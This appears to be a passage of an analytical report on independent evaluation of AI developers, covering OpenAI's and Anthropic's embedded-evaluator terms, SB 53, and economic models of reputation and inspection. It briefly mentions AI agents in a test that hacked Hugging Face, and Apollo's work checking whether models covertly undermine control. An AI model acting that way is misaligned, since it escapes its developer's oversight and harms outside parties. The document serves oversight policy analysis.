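OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases, so readers can at least see where they are relying on the investigators' interpretation.

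The report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They knew that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Admitting this influence is to their credit, but it gives readers a reason to rely more on the report's facts than on its tone, including its warm praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

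### What a redaction notice is worth

The right to tell readers that a report has been redacted can be almost as valuable as the right to publish the finding. Suppose half of all developers have a serious fault in their monitoring. Evaluators find the fault in 80 per cent of the developers that have it, and mistakenly report a fault in 5 per cent of those that don't. If evaluators can publish everything, a report without a finding lowers a reader's estimate of the probability of a fault from 50 to 17 per cent.

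Suppose developers remove half of all unfavourable findings without saying so. Readers can't tell whether a report without a finding had one removed, so such a report lowers the probability only to 38 per cent. If evaluators may say that a redaction removed something important, a report with neither a finding nor a notice lowers it to 17 per cent, as it would if nothing were removed. A notice raises it to 94 per cent, as much as the finding itself would (own arithmetic).

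Developers also redact for legitimate reasons, which makes a notice less informative. If developers removed important trade secrets from one in five of the reports that contained no finding, a notice would raise the probability only to 67 per cent (own arithmetic). An evaluator can help by saying what kind of information is missing and which conclusions readers can no longer check.

METR and Redwood worked under stricter terms in another project at OpenAI that same summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how they tested the company's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't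 independently disclose what the company had redacted, and said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its products' safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. A contract can provide for retesting after the fixes. Without retesting, if evaluators report faults and the developer announces that it has fixed them, the public has to rely on the developer's account of the current system.

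### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the September White House accord, in which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. The signatories hadn't specified how to carry out such assessments.

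The four evaluators have quite different terms. The table draws on their announcements and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review that quotes OpenAI at length.

| Evaluator | What it will study | Time | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine the means of controlling them | Six people for four months | Two reports |
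| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later perhaps its monitoring | – | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | – | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

#### Apollo Research

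Apollo Research had already proposed, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's specific claims about safety. The OpenAI pilot applies this approach to four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

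The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use means little if the monitors couldn't have recognised an attempt. Stating the claims beforehand also makes it harder to change what is being tested after seeing the results, but a danger that fits none of the claims could go unnoticed.

In its pilot with OpenAI, Apollo Research will publish one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detectability. Each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work in public an essential part of the pilot.

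Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the contract) or the team can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, the team might be able to confirm this from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours, but it also means that a true statement with no written trace may never be published.

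UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the Apollo team can see relevant code, datasets and training results, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received, and can query versions of a model saved partway through training. Its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible or would threaten security or intellectual property.

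#### Transluce, METR and Goodfire

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will see selected internal tests, many transcripts and the written reasoning of several models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can refuse requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers can learn something from a refusal, especially if the company gives no good reason for it.

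The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which can be the riskiest ones. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that executives can't settle. The committee can then press OpenAI to act on a finding, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether any finding called for action.

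METR will set its own priorities within the selected training run. Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI described the work as less extensive than METR's October proposal. METR had wanted evaluators to ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks more like technical help than an independent assessment, which makes it closer to second-party than third-party evaluation. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work, though he welcomes the extra expertise.

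### How the agreements compare with the evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators had set out what they wanted two months earlier. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, asks for five things:

- evaluators who are independent of the developer and keep full editorial control;
- several evaluating organisations, which can say publicly where they disagree;
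- openness about methods, findings and terms, with redaction only for a limited time and for specific reasons;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- access equal to that of the developer's highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

OpenAI meets the condition on the number of organisations by choosing four with different skills. It partly meets the condition on openness, since Apollo Research and Transluce can explain their terms and the effect of redactions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with that condition, because the letter calls for findings to be released and allows redaction only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

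Transluce says its access will not be comparable to an employee's. Its published terms include a way to appeal OpenAI's decisions but no mention of protection from retaliation. GovAI's researchers also recommend continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, whereas Transluce's pilot is a single six-week study. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller study in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

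The Forum's letter isn't neutral, because its signatories include the head of Transluce and a METR employee, and embedded evaluators would naturally like more access, more protection and steadier funding. Many academics with less to gain also signed. Perhaps the most practical result so far is AEF-1, the Forum's standard set of operating conditions. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe how it worked, which should make its terms easier to compare with other evaluators'.

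### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Several researchers accused OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the Apollo Research team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

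Pre-approval can hide a problem even if nobody intends to hide it. Suppose 10 of 500 employees know about a fault, and OpenAI approves 20 people at random to speak to the evaluators. The chance that any of the 20 knows is only about one in three (own arithmetic). A company that chose the 20 to avoid trouble could reduce that chance to almost nothing. If employees could approach the evaluators freely, one of the 10 might come forward without being asked.

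Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. He was one of three dismissed safety employees who raised this concern, all of whom know the company well but are also in a dispute with it. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't leave OpenAI with so much control over what evaluators can examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

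OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and there is a process for them to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says OpenAI is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the main safety claims.

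The critics are right that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge, but whether the access is enough depends on what each evaluator wants to find out. An evaluator with complete records of one training run may learn more about it than someone with an employee's access but no particular question. But only broad access would let her notice a danger that neither side had thought to include in the scope. Mowshowitz also insists that the programme doesn't fulfil the pledge, though he is glad that OpenAI started it voluntarily with credible partners.

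### Anthropic's programme

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator in Anthropic's programme is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given a six-person METR team employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from the security industry. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the access the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it but said "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", arguing that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

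Anthropic's arrangement with METR therefore seems to allow more access than any of OpenAI's four. Krell's objection applies to both companies, and full access could make the problem worse by giving a small team more to read.

Publication has been more contentious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

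Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators that have already worked with Anthropic control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but the company reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports earlier in 2026, so it should belong to the first group. Faculty's status is less clear, and if Anthropic counts it as new, the company could approve reports that it has also paid for. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of any report.

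A right to approve a report gives the developer more control than a right to redact it. A developer that can only request redactions has to identify particular passages and may have to give a reason, while one with a right of approval can delay the whole report without refusing it, and readers may never learn that the report exists. A fixed publication date would limit such delays. For example, the parties could agree that the developer has 30 days to request redactions, after which the evaluator may publish.

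### Money and other ties

Like METR, Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI but is letting the company cover computing costs. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

Payment alone doesn't disqualify an evaluator, since companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts. The Forum's letter prohibits only payment or rewards that depend on the findings. The Forum also asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An unfavourable report could therefore endanger a relationship worth far more than the evaluation.

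Ownership raises the same concern more strongly. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, readers judging the findings will want to know if a client might make another offer.

Evaluators who take no money from the developer still depend on it for access. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, even if nobody says so. In one documented case, the Hugging Face report's investigators were thinking about future invitations while they edited it. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, as would a rule that a developer can't end an evaluation because of its findings.

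Developers have a legitimate worry about trade secrets, but some of the remedies under discussion would also weaken evaluators. According to Reuters, they include having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Employees may be less candid with evaluators when a colleague is in the room. A ban on simultaneous work would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, it would have prevented METR from working with both OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn.

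### When the law requires a report

The public doesn't have to depend entirely on voluntary agreements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Under it, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. As enacted, the law covers four kinds of incident:

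- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

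A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion falls outside the first three categories. The fourth is harder to apply to the Hugging Face attack. The agents were in a test, but its designers wanted to measure hacking ability, not deception. Someone would also have to judge whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and whether their conduct showed a greater risk of catastrophe. On this reading, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, although a lawyer could argue otherwise.

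A duty to report wouldn't necessarily have informed the public either, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records rules. But the state would have received the report privately and could have asked questions sooner.

In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the state's lawyers can demand documents and question employees under oath, including people OpenAI would not have let an evaluator interview.

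## How inspection changes a developer's incentives

A developer that expects outsiders to check its work has a reason to be more careful. The results on how groups of users learn assumed that the truth about a system is fixed, but a developer decides with each release how much testing to pay for and which safeguards to run. That decision depends partly on what customers will find out.

In the working paper *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), Northwestern University economist Harry Pei studies this kind of learning in retail markets, so any application of the paper to AI is an inference.

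### A patient seller and his buyers

The seller stays in the market indefinitely. A new buyer arrives each period and deals with him once. The seller chooses high or low quality, and the buyer chooses whether to trust him. The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer doesn't trust |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Low quality | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

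A buyer who trusts the seller gains 1 if quality is high and loses 1 if it is low, so she trusts him if she thinks high quality is at least 50 per cent likely. Low quality saves the seller 1 whether or not she trusts him. If they were the only two people in the market, he would supply low quality, she would not trust him, and both would get nothing. If he could commit to high quality, he would earn 2.

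A reputation can take the place of a binding promise when buyers think there is a small chance that the seller is a "commitment type", who always supplies high quality regardless of cost. An ordinary "strategic" seller can imitate the commitment type and hope that buyers come to believe the seller is one.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that this works well if every buyer can see the seller's whole record. Pei (2023) gives the reasoning in *Lecture 13*. A buyer who refuses must think high quality is no more than 50 per cent likely. If the seller supplies it anyway, the probability that he is the commitment type at least doubles. Starting from 1 per cent, that probability passes 50 per cent within six such cases, so at most six buyers refuse (own arithmetic), which is a small loss for a seller who expects to serve thousands.

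### Why learning can become arbitrarily slow

In Pei's market, each buyer sees what every earlier buyer chose, but only the seller's last K actions, where K is a number such as 1 or 10. Pei proved that for any such K, if commitment types are rare enough, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy) in which a patient seller's average payoff is 0, so he earns nothing from his reputation.

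Take K = 1. The first buyer refuses. If the seller supplied low quality in the last period, the next buyer refuses too. If he supplied high quality, she trusts him with a small probability r, and once one buyer has trusted him, he supplies high quality and everybody trusts him from then on. Until then, the strategic seller sometimes supplies high quality and sometimes low, which he will do only if both are worth the same to him. Let δ be his discount factor, the value he puts today on one unit of payoff in the next period. Low quality is worth 0, so

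(1−δ) × (−1) + δ × r × 2 = 0, which gives r = (1−δ)/(2δ).

With δ = 0.99, r is about 0.5 per cent, and buyers refuse a seller who always supplies high quality 198 times on average before one trusts him. With δ = 0.999, they refuse him 1,998 times (own arithmetic). A more patient seller values future trust more, so a smaller chance of earning it is enough to motivate him to supply high quality. Buyers' choices then respond less to what he does, so later buyers learn less from those choices, and the longer wait for trust exactly cancels the benefit of his patience.

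Buyers can't shorten the wait by looking at a seller's recent sales, because strategic sellers also supply high quality some of the time. If buyers expect high quality half the time, each high-quality sale they see doubles the probability that the seller is the commitment type. Ten such sales multiply that probability by 1,024, raising it from one in 10,000 to about 10 per cent. The next buyer also sees only ten sales, so her estimate rises no higher. Pei concludes that small improvements in record-keeping won't help a market with severe mistrust. But the theorem doesn't show that a much longer record would be useless, because the longer the record, the rarer commitment types must be for the proof to work.

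Unlike the herds that form when people learn about a fixed truth, Pei's buyers can never settle permanently on refusing. If they did, a strategic seller would have no reason to supply high quality, so a single high-quality sale would prove that he was the commitment type. With K = 10, a seller who always supplies high quality eventually averages at least 1.73 per period (calculated here from Pei's formula). But that income can arrive so late that it is worth nothing to him at the start.

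The theorem shows that such an equilibrium can exist, not that a market will reach it. But Pei also shows that the seller earns 0 in every equilibrium with two plausible features: the first buyer refuses, and a buyer refuses whenever the previous buyer refused and the seller supplied low quality.

### What changed in the later versions

The 2020 paper attributes slow learning to a short record. A later draft of *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2021) puts more weight on imitation, as does the journal version (Pei, 2022). In that version, each buyer needs to see only the previous buyer's choice, and copies it almost every time. Buyers also worry that the seller will exploit a good reputation by cutting quality and then rebuild it, so a clean recent record doesn't reassure them.

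Imitation hurts a distrusted seller, but it also protects a trusted one. In the 2020 equilibrium, one low-quality sale to a trusting buyer ends trust permanently. In the published equilibrium, the next buyer after such a sale still trusts the seller 99.5 per cent of the time, using the seller's payoffs from the table and δ = 0.99 (own calculation).

The published paper also shows that a patient seller can count on almost the full value of his reputation even when buyers see only his last action, see none of one another's choices, and don't know how long he has been in business. This holds provided that high quality costs him more when buyers distrust him than when they trust him. The payoff table above doesn't meet that condition, since the cost is 1 either way. When the condition is met, letting buyers see one another's choices can make the market worse.

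Two papers study buyers who see only a tally of a seller's past actions, not their order. In *Building Reputations via Summary Statistics*, Pei (2022) finds that a patient seller can secure a good payoff however many recent periods the tally covers. But the seller maintains high effort in every equilibrium only if the tally is short enough, because a longer one weakens buyers' incentive to punish the seller. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) extends the payoff result to tallies of the seller's whole history. For AI, this suggests that a public count of a developer's recent lapses might encourage care more than figures on how many people use its product.

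### Certificates and warnings

Pei also considers buyers who get a private signal about current quality before they decide whether to buy. A regulator with a limited budget might provide this signal by inspecting a small share of goods and either certifying the good ones or flagging the bad ones. The choice between the two matters more than it may seem.

Suppose buyers think 30 per cent of goods are high quality, and the regulator inspects 10 per cent of all goods and makes no errors. The table shows what a buyer should believe under each scheme (own arithmetic).

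| Scheme | What the buyer sees | Share of buyers | Probability of high quality | Does she trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify good goods | Certificate | 3% | 1 | Yes |
| Certify good goods | No certificate | 97% | 0.28 | No |
| Flag bad goods | Flag | 7% | 0 | No |
| Flag bad goods | No flag | 93% | 0.32 | No |

At a 10 per cent inspection rate, 3 per cent of buyers trust a product because of a certificate, and none do because it has no flag. An unflagged product may simply have escaped inspection, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The regulator would have to inspect 57 per cent of goods for the absence of a flag to raise buyers' belief in a product to 0.5. If the seller could suppress half the flags, as a developer might under loose redaction terms, that belief would be 0.31 at the 10 per cent rate. Certificates also have a practical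 advantage, because an honest seller wants people to see them.

Forgery removes most of this benefit. If good products carry a certificate 10 per cent of the time and bad ones carry a fake 5 per cent of the time, a certificate raises a buyer's belief that the product is good from 0.3 to only 0.46, below the 0.5 needed for trust. If 4 per cent of bad products carried fakes, the belief would rise to just above 0.5, but a buyer who started at 0.1 would trust the certificate only if that share were about 1 per cent or less (own arithmetic). A certificate that can never appear on a bad product works for every buyer, however pessimistic.

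Pei uses this to interpret a field experiment in which the economist Jie Bai gave watermelon sellers different kinds of quality label. Most sellers with laser-cut labels, which were hard to copy, worked harder at sorting their melons and gradually won buyers' trust. Sellers with ordinary stickers behaved much as before. The result fits the theory, though Bai did not design the experiment to test it.

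Warnings are more useful than certificates where people already trust the seller. If buyers initially thought a product was 60 per cent likely to be good, warnings would save 4 per cent of them from a bad purchase. Certificates would change nobody's decision, since even an uncertified product would be 57 per cent likely to be good (own arithmetic). Many people already use AI assistants without checking them much, so a published failure may matter more to them than a certificate.

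### Why certificates keep learning above a floor

Pei calls a signal unboundedly informative about high quality if one of its possible results occurs only when quality is high. The published version also counts signals with no conclusive result, as long as their likelihood ratios have no upper limit. When the seller has only two actions, he is guaranteed almost his full commitment payoff in every equilibrium if he is patient enough and the signal is unboundedly informative. If the signal isn't unboundedly informative and commitment types are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which he earns 0.

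A buyer who sees a perfect certificate trusts the seller whatever she thought before. If she would also trust him without one, he already earns 2. If she would not, her choice depends on whether she saw a certificate, so everyone who comes later can learn from her choice even if nobody else saw the certificate.

A result by the economist Olivier Gossner limits how long this can take. Let dₜ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between how buyer t's choice is distributed if the seller always supplies high quality and how it is distributed given what people expect of him. Then, for a seller who always supplies high quality,

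E[Σ dₜ] ≤ −ln π₀,

where π₀ is the initial probability that he is the commitment type. If π₀ is 1 per cent, the total can't exceed 4.6. This is the most that buyers can be surprised by his good conduct before they come to expect it.

When 10 per cent of goods are inspected, buyers refuse uncertified goods as long as they think high quality is less than about 53 per cent likely. In that range, each choice adds at least 0.018 to the total, which is limited to 4.6. If buyers see all the earlier choices but none of the seller's past actions, the seller will meet on average at most about 256 buyers who would refuse an uncertified good (own arithmetic). This maximum doesn't depend on the seller's patience. Without certificates, the amount each choice adds, dₜ, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1−δ, so the limit of 4.6 allows ten times as many refusals when 1−δ falls to a tenth of its value.

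When there are three or more levels of quality, even a perfect certificate can fail. Pei gives an example in which buyers trust a committed seller and a strategic one equally often, so no one can tell from the buyers' choices which type the seller is. The guarantee holds again if signals have a consistent order, so that better quality always makes a better signal relatively more likely, and if the payoffs are ordered in a similar way. An AI developer has far more than two options, so the two-action result is only a guide.

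### From goods to AI models

When the model is applied to AI, the developer is the seller, customers are the buyers, and quality is the care taken over a release. The model fits well in some ways. Developers expect to be in business for years, and customers can see one another's choices more easily than they can see how a company prepared its latest release. Old evidence also loses value as AI systems change, which has much the same effect as a short record.

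However, an AI system's behaviour is random, so no finite test can prove that its developer took care. The clinic's 300 safe answers in a row favoured the lower failure rate by only about 15 to 1. If careful developers had the lower rate and careless ones the higher, a customer who initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the developer was careful would raise that to 87 per cent, but one who started at 1 per cent would reach only 13 per cent (own arithmetic). More trials would help, but any fixed number of them can shift the odds only by a limited amount, so the test can't be unboundedly informative.

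A certificate can come closer to proof when it covers a discrete act, such as running a cyber classifier on every request to a named model version last week. An inspector with access to the developer's servers could check this, and the certificate could state the version, the safeguard and the dates. If the inspector approved only one false claim in 1,000, the likelihood ratio would be about 1,000, and even the customer who initially gave the claim a 1 per cent chance of being true would raise that to 91 per cent (own arithmetic). The certificate would still fall short of proof, because an inspector can make mistakes and a determined developer can present manipulated answers or a different version.

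This near-proof supports a narrower claim. The certificate confirms the high quality that Pei's buyers want, but a hospital wants safe advice, and knowing that a filter was running doesn't establish that the filter works. The developer may also put its effort into whatever the certificate covers and neglect the rest. An inspector can reduce the first problem by certifying only safeguards that have done well in tests, and the second by not announcing which safeguards it will check for each release.

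In Pei's model, buyers arrive one at a time and never return, but a business customer may stay with a developer for years, negotiate a contract and sue over a breach. Because these customers can punish poor conduct directly, a developer may have a stronger incentive to behave well than in Pei's model. Consumers who try a free assistant for an evening are closer to Pei's buyers.

### When users rely on the media

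In Pei's model, buyers and sellers reason perfectly about one another. Several overlapping research teams have instead built models explicitly about AI using evolutionary game theory, in which people try a strategy and copy others who seem to be doing better.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers who choose between safe and unsafe products in a market without government regulation. Each user always adopts the product, never adopts it, or follows either a careful or a careless news source. The careful source costs something and judges a developer correctly with probability q, while the careless one is free and no more accurate than a coin toss.

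A safe developer pays an extra cost c and gains b from each user who adopts. From the payoffs, safety is the more profitable choice if

g × (2q−1) × b > c,

where g is the share of users who follow the careful source. The rest don't affect the comparison, because their decisions don't depend on what the developer did. If safety costs a fifth of the benefit from adoption and the source is right 90 per cent of the time, a quarter of users must follow it. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, all of them must (own arithmetic).

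Users will pay for careful reporting only if they expect it to change what they do. Suppose a user loses twice as much from an unsafe product as they gain from a safe one, and a careful source costs a tenth of that gain and is right 90 per cent of the time. Paying for the source and following it is then the best option only when about 27 to 89 per cent of developers are safe (own arithmetic). Users do better to avoid AI below that range and to adopt it without checking above it. Good reporting can therefore lead so many developers to make safe products that users stop paying for it, and developers then have less reason to stay safe.

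In their simulations, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find that cooperation collapses if reporting is too inaccurate, or if either reporting or safety is too expensive. Reporting must be more accurate when investigation costs more. They also give examples of changes that followed press coverage. After a Vox investigation, for example, OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising the company.

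*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) describes a related model that adds regulators and lets commentators decide whether to investigate. A commentator gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses it from a wrong one. Commentators who investigate are always right, and those who don't are wrong with probability p. If users follow the recommendations, investigating is worthwhile when its cost is less than p times the sum of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong (own derivation from the payoff table). If users ignore commentators, investigating is never worthwhile.

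It also matters whom the commentators investigate. If they all report accurately on developers, users avoid unsafe products without a regulator's help, so a regulator gains nothing by doing its job well. If they report on regulators instead, users adopt AI only where regulation is effective, and the regulator benefits from that adoption. Developers then choose safety if the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the cost of making it safe. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that good governance depends on managing the costs and rewards of high-quality commentary. They also had language models play the four roles, but a model's choices in a game described to it are weak evidence of what companies or journalists would do.

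### When users trust or check

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents another model, in which users deal with the same developer repeatedly and can check its conduct themselves. It defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others check every time and stop using a product that turns out to be unsafe. Users following two other strategies save effort by checking only occasionally after a run of good or bad experiences. The model includes regulation only as a penalty on unsafe developers.

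The analysis finds three simple stable outcomes:

- nobody adopts, and developers make unsafe products;
- everybody adopts unsafe products, which can last if the products still have some value to users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety;
- everybody adopts safe products, which requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety.

When unsafe products do users net harm, the outcome in which nobody adopts the product is stable no matter how large the penalty is. A developer without customers gains nothing from making a safe product, and in this model it faces no penalty for making an unsafe one. The result resembles the mistrust in Pei's market, but it arises differently.

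Easy checking can make up for a weak penalty, at least for a while. In one set of simulations, each adoption is worth 4 to the developer, making the product safe reduces that by 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe product is only 0.1. If everyone adopts without checking, the developer earns 3.9 per round from an unsafe product and 3.5 from a safe one. But a user who checks will abandon an unsafe product after the first of ten rounds, so the developer earns an average of only 0.39 per round from her. Once more than about 11 per cent of users check and the rest always adopt, the developer earns more from a safe product (own arithmetic).

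That minority is hard to maintain because users who don't check get the same safe products without the burden of checking. When checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly, developers in the simulation became fully safe. When it reduced the payoff by 0.5 per round, an eighth of a safe product's value to the user, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it reduced the payoff by 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. Checking only occasionally helps by making this loss smaller. With a safe developer, a user who checks three times and then one time in four loses 47.5 per cent as much over ten rounds as a user who always checks (own arithmetic).

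Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn from their own experience instead of copying others. When these learners tried random strategies more often, 56 per cent of developers remained safe even with a checking cost of 2, because some users kept checking by chance and this made unsafe products less profitable. An independent evaluator could keep up some checking deliberately, and one published audit could save thousands of users from doing their own.

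The penalty in this model applies whenever someone adopts an unsafe product, so in practice it has to represent the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A developer that thought it had a one-in-five chance of being caught would expect to pay at most $200,000, so the fine alone would deter it only from skipping safety measures that cost less than that (own arithmetic). Lost customers and lawsuits could add much more to the expected penalty.

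### What the simulations cannot show

These models show which outcomes follow from their assumptions, but not how large the effects are in real markets. The researchers chose the payoffs rather than measuring them, so a checking cost of 0.5 doesn't establish a threshold for actual users. Balabanova and colleagues used models partly because clear data on the effects of different kinds of regulation don't yet exist. The three papers share several authors and similar methods, so their agreement on the value of accurate, low-cost information isn't independent confirmation.

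The models also assume better evidence than users would have in practice. In *Trust or Check?*, users who check learn whether a developer is safe after a single round, while the clinic would need hundreds of trials to tell two failure rates apart. Developers are either safe or unsafe, and everyone is equally likely to deal with everyone else. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge leaving out differences in people's ability to monitor and the fact that outsiders see only some incidents. In the media model, users' recommendations are right or wrong at random, but real readers of the same newspaper share its mistakes, which could push a whole market in the wrong direction at once.

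To show that inspection changes developers' conduct, researchers would need data on what developers did before and after it began, such as how many tests they ran or how often they delayed a release. Illinois's audit requirement could provide a comparison once it takes effect, because it exempts developers below a revenue threshold. But too few companies may be close to the threshold for a convincing result, and some below it may adopt similar audits anyway to satisfy customers.

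## Choosing between methods by cost, privacy and timing

Companies that use AI systems must decide by a set date and on a limited budget, so they can't wait for better data on how inspection changes developers' conduct. Suppose an online retailer is about to launch a customer-service agent that will handle a million conversations a month. The agent can look up orders, and in one of every 10,000 conversations it will reveal another customer's name, address or purchases. That would mean about 100 leaks a month, but the retailer doesn't know this yet. The figures in this example are assumed or calculated from assumed rates.

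### Five methods compared

The retailer could leave customers to discover the fault for themselves, collect their reports, hire red-teamers, commission an audit or monitor real conversations.

| Method | What it can establish | Who bears the cost | Whose data it exposes | When the result arrives | How fast it goes out of date | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private user experience | That a failure can happen | The user | Nobody's beyond the conversation itself | Immediately | At the next update, which the user may not notice | One user |
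| User reports | That a failure has happened, and where to look for more | Users who write them and staff who check them | The reporter's, and that of anyone the conversation mentions | Days to months after launch | At the next update, though old transcripts remain useful as tests | The recipient, unless someone publishes them |
| Red-teaming | That a failure is possible in the tested set-up | The developer, the customer or a sponsor | Nobody's, if the testers invent the records | Hours to weeks, before or after launch | When the model, tools or safeguards change | Whoever commissioned it, unless the contract allows publication |
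| Audit | Whether a claim or control holds, and sometimes why it failed | Usually the company under audit | Staff's, and sometimes customers' | Days for one control, months for a company | Slowly for procedures, quickly for models | The company and perhaps a regulator; the public may get a summary |
| Monitoring | How often a failure occurs in use, and when the rate changes | Whoever runs the system | That of every customer in the sample | Only after launch, then within a day at high volume | Each update starts a new count | Whoever runs the system, unless it publishes the figures |

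### A procedure for choosing

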